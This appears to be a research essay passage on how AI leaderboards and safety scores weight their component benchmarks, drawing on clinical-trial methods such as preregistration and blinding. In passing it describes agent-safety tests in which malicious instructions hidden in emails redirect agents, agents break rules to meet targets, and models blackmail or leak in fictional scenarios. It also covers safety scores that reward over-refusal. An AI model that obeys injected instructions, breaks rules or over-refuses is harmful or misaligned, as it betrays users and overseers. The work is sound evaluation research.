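| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
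| FrontierCode (changes to real software) | – | – | – | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – | – |
| CritPt (physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | – | – | 15 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts and false claims) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |

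The reasons changed during the year. For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) wanted more emphasis on agents, whose share rose to 34%, and removed an instruction-following test because it was saturated. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, also because of saturation, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a second reason for that version's changes, which was to make the index harder to game. Developers can train a model on a test's questions or answers if these are public. Tests with private material made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2, about twice the earlier share, and 45% in version 4.3. Version 5.0, announced on 27 October, raised their share to 60% and returned to four equal categories (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot rerun them to check the score.

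Every component changed between versions 4.1 and 5.0, within about four months. Tests that were not in version 4.1 make up 55% of version 5.0's weight. The other 45% is on four tests that Artificial Analysis had revised or replaced with harder versions.

The index also had small updates between the large ones. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade answers, which raised scores slightly and left the rankings mostly unchanged. The methodology page lists two more updates in September and one in November, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page shows that the index had reached version 5.0.2.

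These revisions changed the scores of unchanged models. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in version 4.1.1 and 51 in version 4.3, about a month later. Claude Fable 5 went from 60 in version 4.1 to 50 in version 4.3. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who republishes the scores, warns that figures from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. His warning applies to one of the main results from the launch of version 5.0, that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests and newly released models could each account for part of that change.

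A revision can also affect which model ranks first without changing the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2. Version 4.3 replaced the banking test and upgraded Terminal-Bench but kept their weights at 5% and 10%, and the two models tied at 53. Astra scored higher on both new tests. Its Terminal-Bench lead of 59.1% to 52.0% is worth 0.7 index points at the 10% weight, and would have been worth 1.1 at the 16% weight the test had in June.

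Scaling adds another weight that the table does not show. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which rise and fall with wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. To convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 85 Elo points, roughly what Astra had over an earlier OpenAI model in September, therefore adds about 0.6 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled that without changing the stated weight of 15%. A new weak model can stretch a min-max scale but not this one, because the range is fixed and Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it joins the index. The company reserves the right to change the range later.

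Artificial Analysis could see many of the relevant results when it made these changes, since it had already published scores on the tests it kept. It also had to look at scores to tell whether a test was saturated. The weights were therefore post hoc for models already in the index, but prespecified for models released between this revision and the next. The company says it held back updates before version 4.2 to keep the index stable while several major models were launching.

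### Weights computed from the score table

Developers can also avoid choosing weights by hand and use a formula that takes them from the table of results. One such formula is CRITIC, which the Benchmark Health Index uses to rate benchmarks rather than models. It gives each component a weight proportional to

Cⱼ = σⱼ Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ)

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of component j after min-max scaling and rⱼₖ is its correlation with component k. A component gets a high weight if its scores vary widely and if it has little in common with the others. Like O'Brien's GLS test, CRITIC reduces the weight of overlapping components, but its weights can never be negative because no correlation exceeds 1.

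The CRITIC formula treats noise the same way as useful new information. Suppose two safety tests have a correlation of 0.9, and someone adds a third component of random numbers, uncorrelated with either. If all three have a standard deviation of 0.3, the two real tests each get 0.3 × (0.1 + 1) = 0.33 and the random one gets 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.60. After rescaling to 100%, the random numbers have 48% of the weight and the real tests 26% each. CRITIC is therefore safe to use only after someone has checked that every component measures something worth knowing. It also does not account for how serious a failure on each test would be.

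The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a model passes a test item as

p = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's level, z is the item's difficulty, and σ now stands for a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When the level equals the difficulty, the probability is 50%. Epoch's index applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks, adding a slope for how steeply each benchmark's scores rise with the model's level. Epoch then finds the levels, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table of scores, and each model's level is its headline score.

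In this method, the influence of a result depends on the AI model as well as the test. In the Rasch model, the information an item provides is p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's probability of passing it. This is 0.25 for an item that the AI model passes half the time and 0.0475 for one that it passes 95% of the time. The easier item provides about a fifth as much information, so saturated tests lose influence without anyone removing them. An AI model that passes every item has no finite level, because a higher level always fits its results better. The Stanford AIMS Lab fitted the Rasch model to the HarmBench results and found that one of the 81 AI models had the same result on every item, which left its level unbounded.

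The method can also compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided results from enough other models link those benchmarks. An index built this way can therefore replace old benchmarks without starting a new scale, though each new result may slightly shift every model's estimate. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5.0 to track ability on one continuous scale.

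Giving each model a single level assumes that one underlying quality explains most of the differences between models. That may be too simple for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that it took three factors to explain most of the variation across eight benchmarks.

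## Whether safety benchmarks measure one thing

If every safety benchmark measured the same quality, they would all rank models in roughly the same order, and the weights in a headline safety score would hardly matter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea with eight benchmarks, 5,255 questions and up to 192 models.

### Eight benchmarks, two or three factors

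They began by estimating each model's level on each benchmark, counting a safe answer as a pass. To the Rasch model of item response theory, with its level θ and difficulty z, they added a discrimination a for each question:

p = σ(a(θ − z))

If a question has a discrimination of 0.5, a model one unit above its difficulty passes 62% of the time and a model one unit below passes 38% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, so a pass or fail is much stronger evidence about the model.

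Every model then had eight levels, one for each benchmark. Factor analysis is a way to find a smaller number of hidden scales that could produce the correlations among those levels. For example, if pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry, but their French marks are unrelated to either, two scales describe the three sets of marks almost completely.

For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single factor fits badly by every criterion. Some criteria favour two factors over three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that they cannot settle the choice with their data. They use three, which group the benchmarks as follows.

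| Benchmark | What it tests | What grades the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual literary styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
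| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching of set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | Matching of set phrases | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank models similarly. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness is moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65) and almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

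The factor names may mislead, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusals but belongs to the truthfulness factor. The three groups also match the three broad ways of grading answers, so grading might explain part of the pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found good reason to suspect this. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When they divided scoring formats only into grading by a language model and everything else, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. But grading cannot explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs against the other three tests in its group, since language models grade all four.

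Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score meant refusing more harmless requests. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard rose from −0.18 to +0.78. A 25-question test then reproduced the models' ranking on the three-benchmark average with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the correlation using 25 randomly chosen questions rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

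The original direction is right, even though it makes the components disagree. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it rewards over-refusal, which makes it a poor safety score.

### Rankings of AI agents

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers, and researchers have built separate benchmarks to test its actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a target that it might break rules to meet.

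The table shows four of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher figures are worse. The table leaves out InjecAgent, on which ten of the twelve models had no failures.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.16) | 1.00 (0.98 to 1.00) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.13) | 1.00 (0.98 to 1.00) | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
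| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.56) | 0.36 (0.26 to 0.47) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.84) | 0.40 (0.34 to 0.46) | 0.67 (0.56 to 0.76) |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Its intervals do not overlap with those of Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the three benchmarks, so chance is a poor explanation for the change in the two models' order.

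Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks. Four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, so the benchmark rankings agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The exact value depends on how the calculation treats ties, and ten of the 11 models tied on InjecAgent. Recomputing W from the published failure rates, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is also below the chance average.

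Eleven models are too few to rule out modest agreement. An average correlation of 0.25 between the four rankings would not have been statistically significant. Many neighbouring models also have overlapping intervals, and random error in their order lowers W. The strongest correlation between two benchmarks was negative (−0.53, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench), but it was not significant after correction for six comparisons.

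Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how easily a small sample can mislead. They ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Across 18 models, doing well on AgentHarm had almost no correlation with recognising safe records on R-Judge (+0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like the familiar trade-off between caution and false alarms. A quarter of random sets of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

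With only 18 models, the usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.02 a confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.48. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to 0.39. Models from the same developer often resemble each other, so 18 models provide less information than 18 independent patients would.

Agreement was stronger between two tests that both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks and found a correlation of 0.72 among 19 models (interval 0.17 to 0.97) after adjusting for general knowledge.

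The same audit found a fault in R-Judge that no choice of weights could fix. The benchmark's headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Recognising safe records does not directly raise the score. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so such a model would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

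### Safety scores and general ability

A safety score can also rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared these scores with the models' safety results. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better on the safety test.

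| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's view) | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

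The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general ability than capability benchmarks typically did with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really believe fewer misconceptions, in which case they should score higher on TruthfulQA. But a developer can raise such a score by training a bigger model, so the rise is poor evidence of any work on safety. A low correlation does not show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero.

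These models are now old, and later results are mixed. In models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. After they added newer models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks became −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks became +0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so it is unclear whether either correlation changed.

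Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. Accuracy on BBQ, for example, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other tests of bias, by a margin of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ makes up a fifth of HELM Safety, so that score probably depends partly on reasoning.

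### Double counting

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure much the same behaviour, so averaging them counts it twice. HELM Safety has the same problem because it includes three tests of refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can then raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

The best measurements of how overlap and weights affect a ranking come from a capability leaderboard. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Scores on two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, but together the two held a third of the weight. Removing MMLU-Pro left about 97% of model pairs in the same order but dropped the leading model to fourth place.

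They then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when most of the weight usually fell on one or two benchmarks. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the weights do. Of the 15 possible sets of four benchmarks, the best kept about 97% of pairs in their original order and the worst kept 88%. The comparison is not quite fair, because they judged the weights by whether the leader changed and the sets by the whole ranking. Dropping a benchmark also changes the weights, since it sets one of them to zero. Still, developers who debate whether a test deserves a weight of 15% or 20% may be neglecting the more important question of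 whether to include it.

Developers also have to check for overlap between benchmarks among the models they intend to compare. On this leaderboard, MATH and MuSR, tests of mathematics and multistep reasoning, had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 well-known models but about +0.5 among all 4,576. The full set included many more small models, which tend to do badly on both.

### Combining tests that disagree

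None of this rules out a headline safety score. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which rates newborns on five signs that need not correlate or share a hidden cause. Trial composites work the same way. The usual conditions for combining outcomes concern their importance, frequency and response to treatment, and don't require the patients who have strokes to be the ones who have heart attacks. Refusal and over-refusal resemble the effects of a blood thinner, which prevents strokes but causes bleeding. A trial team can combine strokes and bleeding once it has weighted them.

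Weights matter much more when the correlations between tests are low or negative. Suppose a score combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard after scaling them to the same spread. The first two have a correlation of 0.89, and each has a correlation of −0.72, the middle of the reported range, with OR-Bench-Hard. The table shows how closely the score would follow each test as OR-Bench-Hard gains weight and the other two split the rest equally.

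| Weight on OR-Bench-Hard | Correlation of score with each refusal test | Correlation of score with OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.85 | −0.32 |
| One-half | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Two-thirds | −0.34 | 0.89 |

With equal weights, models that are better at answering harmless requests tend to get lower safety scores, even though the index includes OR-Bench-Hard to reward that ability. The scores in the first and last rows correlate at only 0.15. If all three tests correlated with one another at 0.9, the same change of weights would produce scores that correlate at 0.99.

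Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, no positive weights can give their weighted average a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. The limit is 0.97 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but only 0.37 for two tests with a correlation of −0.72. In the second case, a reader who sees only the average learns little about either result.

In a weighted average of the failure rates that Li and colleagues published for AgentHarm, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the safest of the 11 models depends on the weights. If AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench share the remaining weight equally, Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest when AgentDojo has less than about 18% of the weight, Qwen 3.5 Plus is the safest between 18% and 83%, and Grok 4.20 is the safest above that. Equal weights give AgentDojo a third, which is well inside the middle range, so small changes to them would not change the leader. A developer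 worried mainly about rule-breaking and another worried mainly about hidden instructions could reasonably choose different models.

Even when tests are highly correlated, the top-ranked model can depend on their weights. All six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard were positively correlated across its full set of models, yet random weights changed the leader in 38% of draws. Correlation across thousands of models is little guide to the order of the best few when their scores are close.

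### Severity and real harm

The correlations show where weights matter, but choosing the weights requires judging how much harm each failure would do. Most benchmarks provide little basis for that judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

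Frequency is missing too. Patients in a trial have strokes and heart attacks at rates that reflect their actual risk. A benchmark's developers choose how many questions to ask on each subject, and its failure rate applies only to requests of that kind. To estimate harm in use, they would need

expected harm = Σ eᵢfᵢsᵢ

where eᵢ is how often users make requests of type i, fᵢ is the model's failure rate on them and sᵢ is the harm from one failure. The weight on each failure rate should then be eᵢsᵢ.

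Suppose one type of harmful request occurs 1,000 times in every million and another occurs 10 times. Model A fails on 1% of the common type and 10% of the rare type, and model B does the reverse. Both have a failure rate of 5.5% when the two types are averaged equally, but A fails about 11 times per million requests and B about 100 times. Yu and colleagues likewise calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use. If the rare failures were a thousand times as harmful as the common ones, A would be more dangerous.

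Even good figures for frequency and severity would leave doubt about the failure rates. Yu and colleagues describe benchmark scores as proxies for proxies, because test prompts stand in for real situations and a number stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test only single exchanges, but people can also lead a model towards harm over a long conversation.

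Trialists face a similar problem when they use a blood marker to stand in for kidney failure, but they can follow patients long enough to see who needs dialysis. Safety researchers have rarely made the equivalent check. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that developers had not validated the results against records of incidents involving deployed agents.

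## Which trial safeguards work for AI safety scores

A trial compares two treatments once, in patients who had no results when the team wrote its plan, whereas a leaderboard ranks dozens of known models on the same questions and repeats the ranking whenever a new model comes out. The scores of existing models are often public before anyone sets the weights. Benchmarks saturate, so a score whose formula never changes eventually stops separating the best models. No regulator can reject a score because its developers abandoned their plan, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary. AI developers can train a model to do well under the published weights, but a drug is the same molecule whatever the protocol contains.

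Nobody seems to have tested trial safeguards on a headline safety score, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Does it work for safety scores? | Main change it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Yes, for models that come out later | A rule for replacing saturated tests |
| Public registration | Yes, but nobody has to do it | The registry entry must contain the whole formula |
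| Blinding | Well for graders, poorly for people who set weights | Questions about harms that name no test or model |
| Elicited values | Yes | Conversion from harm per failure to weight per test |
| Ranking by severity | Poorly | Minimum standards instead of pairwise wins |
| Error correction | Only against chance differences | Results under a range of weights as well |
| Component reporting | Yes, more easily than in trials | A rule for missing results |

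### Fixing weights before the next model

As with the Artificial Analysis index, weights that somebody fixes today count as prespecified only for models that nobody has tested yet.

New models arrive so often that evaluators can use them as fresh data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* for researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to label texts. These researchers can keep rewording the instructions until the labels support a claim. Under the protocol, they settle every detail of the analysis on current models, register those details with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released.

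Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. The team tried 11 combinations of wording and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. The reviews produced 23 false effects, 17 of which (74%) disappeared on the next model. The diaries produced 44, of which 32 (73%) disappeared.

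Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

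Many of the false effects were probably due to chance. In the published results for the diaries, 24% of all valid runs produced a false effect. Combinations that had just produced one did so again 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some combinations had a lasting bias.

Safety scores would probably show both patterns. Weights that favour a model because it got lucky on one test should stop helping its developer when the next model arrives, while weights that favour a company because all its models are cautious would keep helping it. Registering weights before the next release therefore protects against fitting noise, but not against favouring a developer's lasting strengths. Justifying the weights by something other than the scores, such as how much harm each failure does, guards against that favouritism.

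Waiting for a new model is not enough without the commitment. Five of the 22 runs on Grok 4.20 produced a false effect, so a researcher who was free to search after the model's release could have found one.

Weights cannot stay fixed forever, because tests saturate. A score's developers can prepare for this with a rule such as "replace any test on which the five best models all exceed 95%". The rule determines when to remove a test, but someone still has to choose its replacement, and that person usually knows how current models perform on the candidates. Publishing the old and new versions of the score side by side for a while would help, as it does when a trial's plan changes.

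*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers similar advice for experiments that randomly give some people access to AI and then measure how well they do. One of its 33 guidelines calls for a single primary outcome or a "pre-registered composite with justified weighting", so that researchers state their trade-offs before they know the results. Under the guidelines, researchers who change the outcome after seeing data should report both analyses. The guidelines exclude studies based purely on benchmarks, and nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research. The reasoning about composites still applies to safety scores, because it does not depend on random assignment.

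### Registering a plan that nobody enforces

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering AI evaluations of any kind, including benchmarks. It compares AI developers with drug companies, since both gain from favourable results. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, compare that model only with weaker rivals or pick the most flattering metric. Under the protocol, evaluators set goals, design the evaluation, and write and register a plan before running anything. They may change the plan later if they document and justify each change.

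Few evaluators seem to preregister their plans. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public system that gathers documentation for 635 benchmarks and about 5,800 models. The field for a link to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark, though the system collects most of its information automatically and may have missed some preregistrations. Documentation was sparse in general, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information the system looks for.

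Official and professional guidance supports planning ahead without requiring it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to set an evaluation's objectives and design its protocol, but not how to interpret the results, the step that involves weights. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that researchers should "ideally" specify endpoints in a protocol or statistical analysis plan.

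Registration can still work without a regulator, because outsiders can check a safety score more easily than a trial. In the deramiocel case, rerunning the original plan took an agency with access to patients' records. If a leaderboard publishes its component scores, anyone can apply the registered weights in a spreadsheet and see whether the new weights changed the winner. The registration must also specify the scaling, the version of each test and the treatment of missing results, since any of these can change the ranking even if the weights stay the same.

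A developer could also register twenty sets of weights privately and reveal only the one that gave a favourable score. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same objection to their own protocol and point to defences at two existing registries. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and OSF makes every entry public after a set period.

Registration also doesn't improve a poor test, so a registered safety score could still reward over-refusal. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a proposal for a related field, acknowledges that pre-registration doesn't guarantee that researchers are measuring what they mean to measure.

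### Keeping the scores away from the weights

Blinding transfers well to grading answers. The guidelines for AI trials recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the answers and using graders who have no other part in the study. The people who run a leaderboard can do all of this, although a grader may still recognise a model by its style.

The people who set weights are much harder to blind. Anyone expert enough to judge how much a jailbreak test matters probably knows which company's models do well on it. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking about harms instead of tests, without naming any model, and by excluding people who work for the companies on the leaderboard. Ordinary users would know less about the rankings, but they would also be less able to judge the harms.

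A formula can be blind in a way that experts cannot. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, compute weights from written descriptions of the benchmarks, without using the scores. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions are close together. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

uᵢ = 1 ÷ Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2h²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between descriptions i and j, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, which contributes 1. A benchmark unlike any other therefore gets 1, and two with identical descriptions get ½ each.

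To test the method, Lin and Lin collected scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, most of which measured ability rather than safety. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four copies and checked how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with description-based weights.

Missing results can reverse this advantage. With four copies, the original and each copy get one-fifth of the weight intended for their subject, so a model with a result on the original but none of the copies has only one-fifth of the intended weight on that subject. When each copy had results for only a quarter of the models tested on the original, the average movement was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal ones. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights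 separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had results on.

The method guards well against counting the same test several times, but it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. It also predicted models' rankings on held-out benchmarks no better than equal weights did. In a separate set of tasks, similarity between descriptions had almost no relation to whether scores moved together after adjusting for general ability (0.01, interval −0.03 to 0.06). Lin and Lin acknowledge that they designed part of the study after seeing earlier results, so they were not entirely blind to the scores, even though the formula doesn't use them.

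### Asking people how bad each failure is

The methods that trials use to elicit values can be applied to AI safety scores with little change. A survey can ask how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one answer to a dangerous request, just as trial surveys ask how many strokes are as bad as one death. Someone then has to convert the survey responses into test weights, taking into account how often each situation arises.

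The weight of each test should depend on how common the relevant requests are as well as how serious each failure is. Suppose a panel says that 20 refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one harmful answer, and harmless requests of the relevant kind are 100 times as common as harmful ones. A one-point rise in the over-refusal rate then does five times as much damage as a one-point rise in the rate of harmful answers, so the over-refusal test should get five times the weight of the refusal test. Weighting by seriousness alone would instead give the refusal test 20 times the weight of the over-refusal test.

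Choosing whom to ask is also harder than in a trial, where the patients bear most of the risk. When a model helps someone build a weapon, the people most at risk are not its users. Some tests are also hard to connect to a real event that a survey could describe. People can say how bad a stroke is, but they can't say how bad it is for a model to do harm in a text adventure game until someone establishes what that predicts about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

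Even if both are well informed, a hospital and a software company could reasonably weight privacy, honesty and over-refusal differently because they use AI for different purposes. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building assessments around each organisation's own objectives. For safety scores, that approach favours a few sets of weights, each for a stated purpose, over one set for everybody.

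### Why rankings by severity can go in circles

Ranking methods suit trials partly because each patient can have every outcome. A benchmark question usually tests only one thing, so there is no second outcome to break a tie. A leaderboard therefore has to apply the ranking to each model's average scores, which gives one comparison per pair of models, whereas TRILUMINATE had 30,625 patient pairs.

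Suppose a leaderboard compares models first on agent safety (how safely a model behaves when it carries out tasks) and then on honesty. Differences of up to five points in agent safety count as ties.

| Model | Agent safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 60 |
| Y | 76 | 70 |
| Z | 72 | 80 |

X and Y tie on agent safety, and Y beats X because it scores higher on honesty. Y and Z also tie on agent safety, and Z beats Y on honesty. But X is eight points ahead of Z on agent safety, so X beats Z. Each model beats one rival and loses to the other, so the leaderboard has no winner.

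A two-group trial can have circles like this among its patients, but it only has to total each group's wins, while a leaderboard has to rank the models. Ranking them by number of wins would make the order depend on which other models are in the pool. If a company released a near-copy of Y, for example, Z would beat both versions and take first place with two wins, even though Z had not changed.

Removing the tie margin ends the circular ranking and gives the order X, Y, Z. Honesty would then matter only when two models had exactly the same agent-safety score, which is rare for an average over hundreds of questions. Sorting the models into fixed bands also gives a consistent order, but that order depends on where the bands begin. If one band runs from 70 to just below 80, the order is X, Z, Y. If it runs from 71 to 81, all three models fall into it, and the order is Z, Y, X.

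Developers of a score can keep the most useful part of a severity ranking by setting a minimum result for agent safety and ranking only the models that reach it. A high honesty score then cannot make up for dangerous behaviour, and the ranking cannot become circular. Choosing the minimum is still a value judgement, and models close to it may pass or fail by chance.

### Correcting for chance

A trial with one primary endpoint tests one difference, whereas a leaderboard of 20 models allows 190 pairwise comparisons. If all 20 models were equally safe, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce an average of 9.5 false differences. The stricter 0.5% threshold in the guidelines for AI trials would reduce that to about one. Using a threshold of 5% divided by 190 would keep the chance of even one false difference below 5%.

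The top score is also likely to be too high. If 20 models are equally safe and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will, on average, be almost two points above the models' true level. Evaluators can reduce the noise by running every model several times and comparing models question by question, as McKinney and colleagues recommend.

These corrections cannot account for unreported attempts. A developer may test many versions of a model privately on public questions and release the one that scores best. The FDA objects for the same reason to analyses that a sponsor picks after a trial fails.

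Much of the disagreement between rankings comes from the choice of weights, not from chance. Suppose model A scores 80 on refusals and 60 on honesty, while B scores 70 and 75, and the tests are long enough that sampling error is negligible. A ranks first if refusals have more than 60% of the weight, and B ranks first if they have less. Both differences are real, so a stricter significance threshold can't settle the order. The test that Nguyen Duc and Wolbers developed for a family of weights could show whether one model beats the other under every weighting in the family, but here it would correctly show that neither does.

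### Reporting every component

This safeguard is easier to apply to models than to patients. Every model can take every test, and an early event doesn't prevent a later one from being recorded. Readers who have the full table of results can also recompute the score with their own weights.

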